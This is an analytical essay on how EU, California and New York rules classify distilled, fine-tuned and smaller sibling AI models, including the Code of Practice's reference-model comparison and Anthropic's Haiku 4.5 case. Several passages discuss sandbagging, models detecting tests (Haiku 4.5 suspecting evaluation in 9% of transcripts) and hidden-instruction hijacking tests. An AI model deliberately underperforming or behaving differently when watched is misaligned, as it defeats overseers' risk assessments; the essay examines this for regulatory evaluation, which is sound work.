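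The Commission has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant, and the indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original training compute. If the original was a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover just the modification, such as documenting the change and summarising the new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and all the duties apply.

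The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed threshold would allow more modification of small models than of large ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high, and the Commission expects most people who fine-tune models to fall below it. According to the guidelines, there may currently be few modifications that reach it.

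The rule has an odd result for very large models. If the original was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one third is about 6.7 × 10^25, so an outsider could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP for further training without meeting the test. A new model trained from scratch would reach the systemic-risk threshold with a fifth of that amount. If the outsider does not know and cannot estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes one third of the legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the 6.7 × 10^25 that would otherwise apply here.

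There is also reason to doubt that one third is the right fraction. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model in general. They assumed that test loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, and that a 2% fall is large enough to rule out chance:

(1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98, so x ≈ 0.144

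On that basis they proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning towards a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. This figure does not directly conflict with the Commission's, because theirs is for detecting a change and the Commission's is for identifying a significant one. At the average slope that Mertens and colleagues found, a third more compute would raise a benchmark score from 50% to about 52%, which is a modest change in general ability.

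Targeted training can achieve far more with less compute. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning, which is a quarter of the compute it had used up to that point. An outsider who turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model at the same ratio would stay below the one-third threshold and would not become its provider under the compute test, though the Commission could still look at the case individually. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute.

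The original provider seems to remain responsible for smaller modifications. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is a heavy duty for a company that publishes weights, because strangers can remove a model's refusals with little computation.

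However, a lower threshold would be hard to enforce. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on the hosting site Hugging Face at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so regulators could not track all of it.

### The open-source exemption

Under the AI Act, providers of openly released models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

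An open-weight model does not always qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. Its licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and the provider may not charge for any of this. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to ask for separate permission. The European Commission's guidelines do allow licence terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, if those terms are proportionate.

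The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The EU grants it partly because open models are already transparent, but transparency does not reduce the harm a model could do if misused. The provider of an open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same duties as the provider of a closed one, although the duty to protect the weights from theft has little effect once anyone can download them. If a developer keeps its frontier model closed and openly releases a smaller related model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the smaller model can qualify for the exemption as long as it counts as a separate model.

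### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

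California's definition of a frontier model does not mention teacher or student models, or synthetic data. It is also unclear about a company that downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it lightly. The result seems to be a frontier model, since the compute total includes the original training run, but it is debatable whether the company has "trained" one. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule to settle the question.

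An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was more explicit. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any such model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A separate category, the "covered model derivative", included exact copies, copies with less fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. All of these start from the large model's weights, so a student model trained from new weights would have been outside the bill, however much it had learned from a covered teacher model.

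New York tried to cover models distilled from larger ones. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December. The original text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. This is the clearest case of a legislature placing a model in a higher class because of its relationship to a larger one.

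The distillation clause never took effect. Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed both the clause and the $100 million test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The definition and the $500 million revenue test for large developers now follow California's law. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027.

In a memorandum accompanying her signature in December, Hochul objected in general terms that the bill would impose broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments address this concern by aligning the act with California's. California has no distillation clause, so alignment meant dropping New York's, but neither Hochul's objection nor the aim of alignment is a judgement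 that distilled models are safe.

The clause would have been hard to apply anyway, because it defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities". A developer would have had to test the smaller model to learn whether the law covered it, and avoiding such tests is the main advantage of a compute threshold.

Several web pages still describe the clause on distilled models as law. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* includes distilled models in its account of the act's scope, as does a National Law Review article written before the amendments. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the later dates and the replacement definition.

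The federal government also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, but it has since revoked the order.

### One student under each law

This example uses invented models. A developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the teacher uses one trillion parameters for each token. The developer then trains a 50-billion-parameter student from new weights, partly on text generated by the teacher. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Another company then downloads the student and fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of its original training compute.

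In the EU, the student's class depends on how much the teacher wrote. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so each token from this teacher costs 2 × 10^12 FLOP. The student can absorb another 7 × 10^24 before it reaches 10^25:

(7 × 10^24) / (2 × 10^12) = 3.5 × 10^12 tokens

If the teacher generates one trillion tokens, the student's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the student remains an ordinary general-purpose model. At five trillion tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 and the EU presumes systemic risk, even though none of the compute used to train the teacher counts. Discarded drafts do count, so a developer that keeps one draft in four reaches the threshold with fewer than 900 billion tokens of finished text. The developer could exclude all the compute used to generate the text by making the text public, but other companies could then train on it too.

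New York's original clause would have narrowly excluded the student. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million. At that rate, the student would cost about $3 million to train, below the clause's $5 million minimum. A student trained with twice as much compute would cost about $6 million, so it would have counted as a frontier model if its capabilities were similar enough to the teacher's.

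| Law | Teacher | Student | Outsider's fine-tune of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | Systemic risk | General-purpose; systemic risk if the teacher wrote more than 3.5 trillion private tokens for it | The outsider does not become a provider, which would take more than 10^24 FLOP |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier model | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Frontier model | Not covered | Not covered |
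| New York, original text of 2025 | Frontier model | Not covered at $3 million; possibly covered above $5 million | Not covered |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered model | Not covered | Not covered |

The student would be classified differently if the developer made it by pruning the teacher to 50 billion parameters and retraining the result with the same 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU would then count the teacher's training as well, for a total of 2.03 × 10^26 FLOP. California's definition, which adds later modifications to the original run, gives the same total. The pruned model would therefore be in the top class in both the EU and California. Yet it may well be less capable than the distilled student, because pruning can destroy much of a model's ability and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of distillation can build a good deal.

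A company that trains its model on answers bought from a rival's closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters the rival's model has, so it can't calculate how much compute was used to generate them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests allowing reasonable estimates in such cases, based for example on market prices for compute.

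### Arguments for counting compute

The main advantage of training compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before the model exists, because it has to plan and pay for a large training run in advance. Erben and colleagues judge that other metrics meet this and a regulator's other needs less well. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies, and cloud providers could in principle check how much a customer used without seeing the model.

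Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, see compute as a first filter. A regulator uses it to find models that may be risky, requires notification and closer study, and then chooses safeguards based on the results. On this view, a threshold that catches some weak models does little harm, since tests will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because it may never get a closer look.

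Compute is harder to dispute than a capability score, but it is not beyond dispute. A developer can estimate it from the architecture, with the 6ND formula, or from the hardware:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × average utilisation

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model could be below the EU's threshold by one method, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and above it by the other, at 1.1 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is about 9.5 × 10^24 for this model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU and the United States also lack any independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or complete.

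### Objections and replies

Developers keep getting more capability from the same compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues describe a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% more compute. They argue, however, that companies have mostly put their efficiency gains into larger training runs, so the most capable models are still those trained with the most compute. This supports using a threshold to identify frontier models, but it does not address their smaller siblings, since developers often use efficiency gains to make those models cheaper.

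Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but the EU has been under pressure to raise it. About 20 models seemed to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and the compute used in training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the Commission can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review twice a year. In the worked example, the teacher would still be above the raised threshold, while the student would be below it even if the teacher had generated all 10 trillion of the student's training tokens. A higher threshold suits a regulator with limited staff, but the classification of derived models would then depend almost entirely on designation.

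Reusing larger models through distillation is a more direct problem, because a company could use it to keep a capable model under a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos collected cases in which distillation saved a large part of the compute. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, used about a tenth as much as ChatGPT, one of its teachers. A company could also report a misleadingly low cost without breaking any rule. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million without counting the teacher, R1.

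The different ways to close the gap give very different totals for the student in the worked example. The EU counts 3 × 10^24 FLOP plus the compute used to generate the teacher's private text. Pistillo and Villalobos would have regulators allow for a compute saving of up to ten times, which brings the student to as much as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold and below California's. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute used in the project, including the teacher's training, for a total of 2.03 × 10^26 FLOP. They would exempt a teacher that someone else had released openly, because its capabilities are already available to everyone. They would still count a teacher that the same developer had released openly within about the last six months, to stop companies from publishing half-finished models to keep them out of the total.

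Of these, the tenfold allowance best fits the evidence on distillation, since a student model tends to be more capable than its own compute suggests but less capable than its teacher. The allowance is still crude, because Pistillo and Villalobos took it from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, and the savings they list range from 60% less compute in one case to a fiftieth of the compute in another. Counting all of the teacher's training compute is harder to evade, but it would put a toy chatbot in the same class as a strong student if both had learned from the same frontier model. Casper and colleagues recognise that closely related models are a problem for any per-model count, and raise the possibility of regulating developers or model families instead, but do not develop the idea.

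The thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. Ansari compares the EU's threshold, the revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to this compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. At that rate, the student from the example could perform like a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than its teacher's training compute. By the same estimate, the teacher could move ahead again if it also used more compute on each answer.

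One reply is that a developer can't know at release how much compute each user will use, so a law can hardly add it to the model's total in advance. Heavy use is also expensive, and a company can see it when the model runs on its own servers. This reply is weaker for open-weight models, which people can run on hardware that nobody monitors. For these, it would make more sense to test the model with a large amount of compute than to adjust the threshold.

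*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) objects more broadly to how the EU identifies systemic risk. It argues that a compute threshold may miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large ones that few people depend on. It adds that large-scale manipulation and discrimination do not require one of the most advanced models. This objection applies especially to smaller versions of frontier models, because companies build them to be cheap enough for constant use. It is weaker for weapons and hacking, where the danger depends on the model being highly capable.

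Supporters of thresholds answer most of these objections by pointing to designation. Erben and colleagues say that the compute test does not have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. But designation depends on someone noticing the danger, and a provider below 10^25 FLOP has no duty under the Act to run the evaluations that would reveal it. The Commission has been able to run its own evaluations since August 2026, but it would first have to identify the right model among the many below the threshold.

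## Classifying a model by comparison with one already assessed

A developer that has thoroughly assessed one model can use it as a reference model for the next. If the reference model was safe enough to release and the new model is no more dangerous, the new one should also be safe enough, and the developer can skip some of the checks. The EU's Code of Practice allows this on certain conditions. Anthropic reasoned similarly in October 2025, when it put a small model in a lower tier than a larger model from the same family.

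*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the EU's conditions for such comparisons. Companies sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, mostly those above the EU's compute threshold, so many small models never need the comparison rule. The rule helps with small models that are still classed as having systemic risk, such as the pruned model from the earlier example.

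### Safe reference models

A model can be a safe reference for one risk but not for another. The Code requires developers to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A model can qualify on its record if it went on the market before the safety chapter came out in July 2025, or if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found the risks acceptable and sent a Model Report explaining why to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The first route is generous because it requires no assessment under the Code, but it is becoming less useful because a new model, even a small one, may well outscore most models from before July 2025.

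The developer also needs enough visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and affordances (such as the tools and computing power available to it). The Code presumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models. It presumes the same for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.

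Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A model with dangerous abilities can therefore be a safe reference if its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

### When a new model is "similarly safe or safer"

The developer starts by identifying the new model's risks and working out scenarios in which each could lead to harm. The comparison can be used only if the developer does not reasonably foresee any scenario that differs materially from those for the reference model. Suppose the reference model can only write text and the new model can also operate a computer. The new model might open a different route to a cyberattack, even if both models have the same exam scores.

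The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must run these benchmarks under the same rules as the Code's full evaluations, which require it to draw out as much of the model's ability as it can by adjusting prompts, tools and computing time, and by fine-tuning.

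The developer must also be unaware of any difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the new model is riskier. This condition covers differences that benchmarks don't measure, such as weaker filters.

An open-weight model may fail this condition if its reference model is closed, because downloaded copies lack the filters on the company's servers. The Code also lists how a developer releases a model and how easily its guardrails can be removed as possible sources of risk. An open-weight model that scores lower than its closed reference may therefore not count as similarly safe, unless it is too weak for the missing safeguards to matter.

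Each comparison covers one version of the new model and one version of the reference model. A version with extra fine-tuning or more tools may need its own comparison.

The developer has to leave a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty, including measurement errors and gaps in its information about the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin. The margin also seems to conflict with the allowance for negligible error, which lets a new model score very slightly above the reference, while a safety margin suggests that it should score clearly below. The two are compatible if the margin widens with uncertainty. A developer comparing two of its own models on a large, reliable set of tests would need very little margin, while one using a short test and a reference it only partly understands would need a lot.

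### What the developer no longer has to do

A model that meets the conditions is exempt from several duties, most of which would let outsiders examine it or read about it.

| Duty | Normal rule | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Required for each systemic risk, unless the developer can't find qualified evaluators | Not required for the risks that the comparison covers |
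| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Covers the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for the risks that the comparison covers |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Required for a developer's most capable models | Not required if the comparison covers every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |
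| Public summary of the company's safety framework | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Not required if all the company's models are similarly safe or safer |

The developer still has to run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the choice of reference and the claim of similarity. For a smaller model in the same family, the main benefit is probably the exemption from outside evaluation, since the six-monthly update applies only to a developer's most capable models anyway.

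A reference can later lose its status, for example after an incident that reveals an unacceptable risk. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or to complete everything it skipped. If it has compared several models with the same reference, it has to do this for all of them.

Six months is a long time to leave a model on the market once the reason for checking it lightly no longer applies, though the Code's other duties limit the potential harm. A serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can itself require the developer to update its Model Report, and safe references count as similar models. If the new model's own risks are found to be unacceptable, the developer must restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards before proceeding. These measures would be much less effective for an open-weight model.

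### Why shared architecture lightens the burden

People who worry about small relatives of frontier models usually treat a shared architecture as a warning sign. Under the Code, it counts in the new model's favour, because the developer has fewer differences to explain. The reasoning is easier to see if the difference in danger between the two models is split into two parts:

difference in danger = difference the tests measure + difference the tests miss

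Benchmarks can estimate only the part of a model's risk that comes from abilities they test. If the developer built the new model and the reference model in the same way, the tests have probably missed much the same things in each, so a lower score is good evidence of lower risk. If the models have little in common, the new one could score lower on every test and still have a dangerous ability that the reference lacks.

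This argument is sound, but experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that it applies better to training data than to architecture. The Code includes architecture, but not training data, in its examples of characteristics to compare. The Model Report must also describe a model's training method and data, and how they differ from those of the developer's other models. A developer that compared two architectures in detail but ignored a new batch of virology papers in the training data would miss the more important difference.

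Shared architecture doesn't earn the status by itself. A sibling with materially higher scores fails however closely it resembles the reference.

### How Anthropic classified Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 explains why the company released the model under ASL-2 when its two most recent models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, were under ASL-3. Because Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller class of model, Anthropic ran "rule-out" evaluations, which were meant to confirm that it did not need ASL-3 safeguards. The model's size affected how thoroughly Anthropic tested it, but Anthropic chose its tier based on the test results.

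Anthropic used only automated tests to decide Haiku 4.5's tier. It held no trials to measure how much the model helped people with dangerous tasks, and no sessions in which experts probed it for dangerous knowledge. It gave low priority to tests on which models already scored near the maximum. Anthropic had arranged for government partners to test earlier models before release, but not Haiku 4.5, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested how easily hidden instructions could hijack the model, which is a different risk.

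Anthropic mainly compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 in May 2025. It tested several versions of Haiku 4.5, including some "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and reported the scores of the version that did best on most tests. This was good practice, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. The released version's results did not differ significantly from those scores.

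| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Haiku 4.5 lower or equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Biological sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Interpreting scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 | No |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Long-form virology, first task | 0.76 | 0.60 | No |
| Long-form virology, second task | 0.17 | 0.58 | Yes |
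| Evading DNA-synthesis screening, criterion 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 | No |
| Hard software engineering problems | 36.6% | 36.7% | Yes |
| Cyber challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 | Yes |

Haiku 4.5 scored much lower on the second long-form virology task than on the first because it did worse at sequence design. Each task has one part on designing genetic sequences and another on designing laboratory protocols, and the overall score is close to the product of the two. On the first task, the model scored 0.87 for sequences and 0.88 for protocols, which multiply to about 0.77. On the second, it scored 0.19 for sequences and 0.87 for protocols, which multiply to about 0.17. Anthropic concluded that the model was not reliably good at sequence design.

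DNA suppliers use synthesis screening to avoid selling dangerous sequences. The test of whether a model can evade this screening has five criteria, and models were still far from the maximum score on only one. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 on that criterion, slightly higher than earlier models, but it did not pass reliably.

Anthropic counted Haiku 4.5 as clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of its five biology evaluations, and judged the results as a whole sufficient to rule out ASL-3. Haiku 4.5 also scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of Anthropic's tests for the next level, ASL-4. In software engineering, both models scored well below the 50% needed to reach the ASL-3 checkpoint. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so the cyber result could not have changed the tier.

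To assess the model's tendencies, Anthropic used a different reference, Sonnet 4.5. In the main test of these tendencies, another AI model put Haiku 4.5 through hundreds of simulated situations, and in 9% of the transcripts Haiku 4.5 openly suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the results less trustworthy. It had examined Sonnet 4.5's internal workings but did not examine Haiku 4.5's. Instead, it described the two models as similar and relied partly on the encouraging findings for Sonnet 4.5 and on that model's good behaviour in use.

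Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 with an older ASL-2 model to judge its capabilities, and with its ASL-3 sibling, Sonnet 4.5, to judge its behavioral tendencies. This makes sense if closely related models tend to behave alike even when their capabilities differ, as some distillation experiments suggest. However, the evidence that Haiku 4.5 behaved like Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from tests that were less reliable because of Haiku 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested.

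### Illustration: the Code's conditions applied to Haiku 4.5

Anthropic made this decision under its own policy, not the Code, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose the Code's safety chapter covers both models and Anthropic wants Haiku 4.5 to count as similarly safe to Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 could serve as the reference because it was on sale before July 2025, Anthropic built it, and we can assume nothing else suggests its risks are unacceptable.

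For cyberattacks, the benchmark condition seems to hold. Haiku 4.5 solved seven fewer challenges, a gap of 22 percentage points. But 32 challenges is a small number. If they were a random sample of hacking tasks, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 32 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 32) ≈ 0.12

The gap is a little less than two standard errors. That is fairly good evidence that Haiku 4.5 was weaker at hacking, but a cautious developer would want more tests before calling the safety margin wide.

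Haiku 4.5 does not meet the condition that all scores be "lower than or equal" for biological weapons, because it scored higher than Sonnet 4 on three of the eight biology results in the table. To give it the status, Anthropic would have to show that these increases were minor and did not materially raise the risk.

Anthropic could make that case fairly easily for the figure-reading test, which is not specific to weapons, and for the screening criterion, on which Sonnet 4 already did well. The first virology task is harder to dismiss, because Haiku 4.5 closed almost two thirds of the gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model that scored 0.85. In Anthropic's favour, someone building a weapon would need sequence design to work reliably, and the second task suggests that with Haiku 4.5 it would not. But a person with access to both models could use whichever was better at each step,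 so Haiku 4.5's failure on one task doesn't cancel its gain on the other.

On these scores alone, the increase on the first task looks too large to call minor. Anthropic could have strengthened its case with more sequence-design tasks or a trial with human participants. Its finding that Haiku 4.5 remained far below the ASL-3 thresholds would also support that case, because it bears directly on whether the risk rose materially.

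A strict reading of "all" would also be unreasonable. Suppose two models are equally capable and small random errors decide which one scores higher on each test. If the errors are independent, the chance that the new model is not ahead on any of eight tests is:

(1/2)^8 = 1/256

Without the exception for minor increases, an equally safe model would almost always fail the comparison. Running more benchmarks would make failure more likely, which would reward careless testing. The exception is therefore necessary, but it means the result often depends on the developer's judgement of what is minor.

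The other conditions would also need some explanation. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to keep track of how much text it could still process in a conversation, and found that this and other changes made it less likely to give up early on long tasks. If Sonnet 4 lacked that training, this is a known difference between the models, and it could also help Haiku 4.5 with long harmful tasks. Anthropic also recommends Haiku 4.5 for work in which many copies run in parallel. The Code lists this kind of scalability as a possible source of risk, so the developer of a small, cheap model should consider whether its low cost allows an attack that would be impractical with a larger, slower model.

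### Why the reference has to be in the lower tier

A comparison of this kind gives an upper limit on a model's risk. Write R for the risk from the reference, N for the risk from the new model and T for the threshold at which the higher tier begins:

if N ≤ R and R < T, then N < T

If the reference model is itself in the higher tier, R is at least T, so knowing that N is no greater than R doesn't show whether N is below T. Haiku 4.5 scored below Opus 4.1 on the first virology task, but that could not have justified a lower tier, so Anthropic needed the comparison with Sonnet 4. Similarly, a finding that GPT-6.2 Sol was weaker than Astra would not have been enough to keep Sol out of OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement.

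A developer may also have put the reference model in the higher tier as a precaution. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. A new model that performs as well as one of these may be harmless, but it should get the same safeguards until better tests resolve the doubt.

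The Code's status doesn't lower a model's tier either. It lets the developer skip the outside evaluation, but not the safeguards. If a high-tier reference model is safe only because of its filters and monitoring, a new model without them has a known difference that could raise the risk, so it won't qualify unless its abilities are much weaker.

The classification also depends on how far the reference model's risk is below the threshold. If the new model is riskier than the reference, it stays in the lower tier only if the increase in risk is smaller than that gap. A developer therefore can't call an increase minor without estimating the gap. The best reference would be capable enough to make the comparison informative, yet clearly in the lower tier.

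### Objections to classifying by comparison

Benchmarks can miss a dangerous ability. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report on an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict risk. Lightweight benchmarks presumably miss more than full evaluations do. A test that has become too easy can also hide an increase in ability. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 both got the top score on three of the five screening criteria, and those scores would have been the same even if Haiku 4.5 had been much better.

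A comparison can work with imperfect tests if they miss about the same things in both models, which is more likely when the two are closely related. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected abilities, and the developer must consider new scenarios before looking at scores. These safeguards are useful but depend on the developer's imagination and honesty, and classifying a model by comparison removes the outside evaluator who might have noticed something the developer missed.

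Small increases can also accumulate over several releases. If each new model served as the reference for the next, and each scored 0.02 higher than the last, eight releases would raise a score from 0.60 to 0.76, though each increase would look minor. The total increase would equal the difference between Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 on the first virology task.

It isn't clear whether the Code allows such a chain. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. The Code also describes a similarly safe model as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment, which suggests that it can't become a reference model. But a developer could argue that its model completed everything the Code required of it. The simplest solution would be to compare every new model with the last one that had a full assessment, including outside evaluation. Developers can do this voluntarily,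 and it takes little extra work because they will already have the older model's scores.

A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The International AI Safety Report warns that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. This is a particular problem when comparing a new model with a reference, because a low score supports placing the new model in a lower risk tier. Haiku 4.5 showed suspicion of being tested in the assessment of its behaviour, but Anthropic did not report any sandbagging in biology. Still, when a model scores 0.87 on one sequence-design task and 0.19 on another, it is worth checking whether refusals, software faults or deliberate failure explain the lower score.

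The Code requires developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging and recommends methods such as fine-tuning, which can bring out an ability that a model doesn't show when asked. The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Inspectors may notice refusals or strange mistakes in these samples. Using several versions of a model, as Anthropic did, also helps reveal sandbagging, though all of them could have the same tendency to sandbag.

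Companies with no suitable earlier model of their own get little from the rule, because they rarely know enough about a rival's closed model to use it as a reference. Even published scores might not help. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The rule therefore favours established companies with large model families. A newcomer that builds on someone else's open-weight model is better placed because it has the parameters, but it may still lack details of the training data and safeguards. The Code offers small companies some help, such as AI Office support in arranging outside evaluations.

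The lack of information is a good reason for this restriction. A comparison with a poorly understood model would need such a wide safety margin that a full assessment might be easier. Comparisons within one company avoid most of this problem because the same staff can run the same tests on both models.

The public has even less information. A company that uses the rule doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, so researchers may be unable to find out which reference model it chose or which increases it disregarded. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects more generally that developers don't have to disclose decisions such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. Deciding that a benchmark is relevant or that an increase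 is minor is a similar choice. The AI Office does receive a justification in the Model Report, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand further documents and request corrective measures.

### Interpretation of the Code in 2026

Developers send the justification to the AI Office and need not publish it, so outsiders can't easily tell how often companies use the rule. The Commission and the companies that signed the Code have publicly discussed other parts of it. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discussed harmful manipulation and risk forecasting at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave a detailed interpretation of the duty to assign responsibility for risk within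 a company.

The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office said at the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 that evidence from a model's actual use can be used in its risk assessment. Such evidence could show that a reference model is more dangerous than its tests suggested, and so start the six-month period for every model that depends on it. The AI Office also said it would accept clauses that let a company release a riskier model because competitors had already released comparable ones, but only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses involve a different kind of comparison, since a safe reference model must have acceptable risks of its own, but the AI Office's strictness suggests that it would not readily accept a loose claim of similarity.

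According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and can issue guidance on its concepts between reviews. That guidance could clarify how large a "minor" increase can be, and whether a model that had no outside evaluation can serve as the reference for another.

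## Different safeguards within one closed model family

A developer that keeps its weights private can set separate filters for hacking and biology within one model, change them after release, and loosen them for customers it has vetted. The models Anthropic released between July and October 2026 show how far the safeguards of closely related models can differ.

### Claude Haiku 5.5 and its siblings

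Haiku 5.5, released in October, is Anthropic's small model for fast, repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* reports that a pre-release version completed 3.3% of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. The larger models in the series, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, completed 46.1% and 67.6%.

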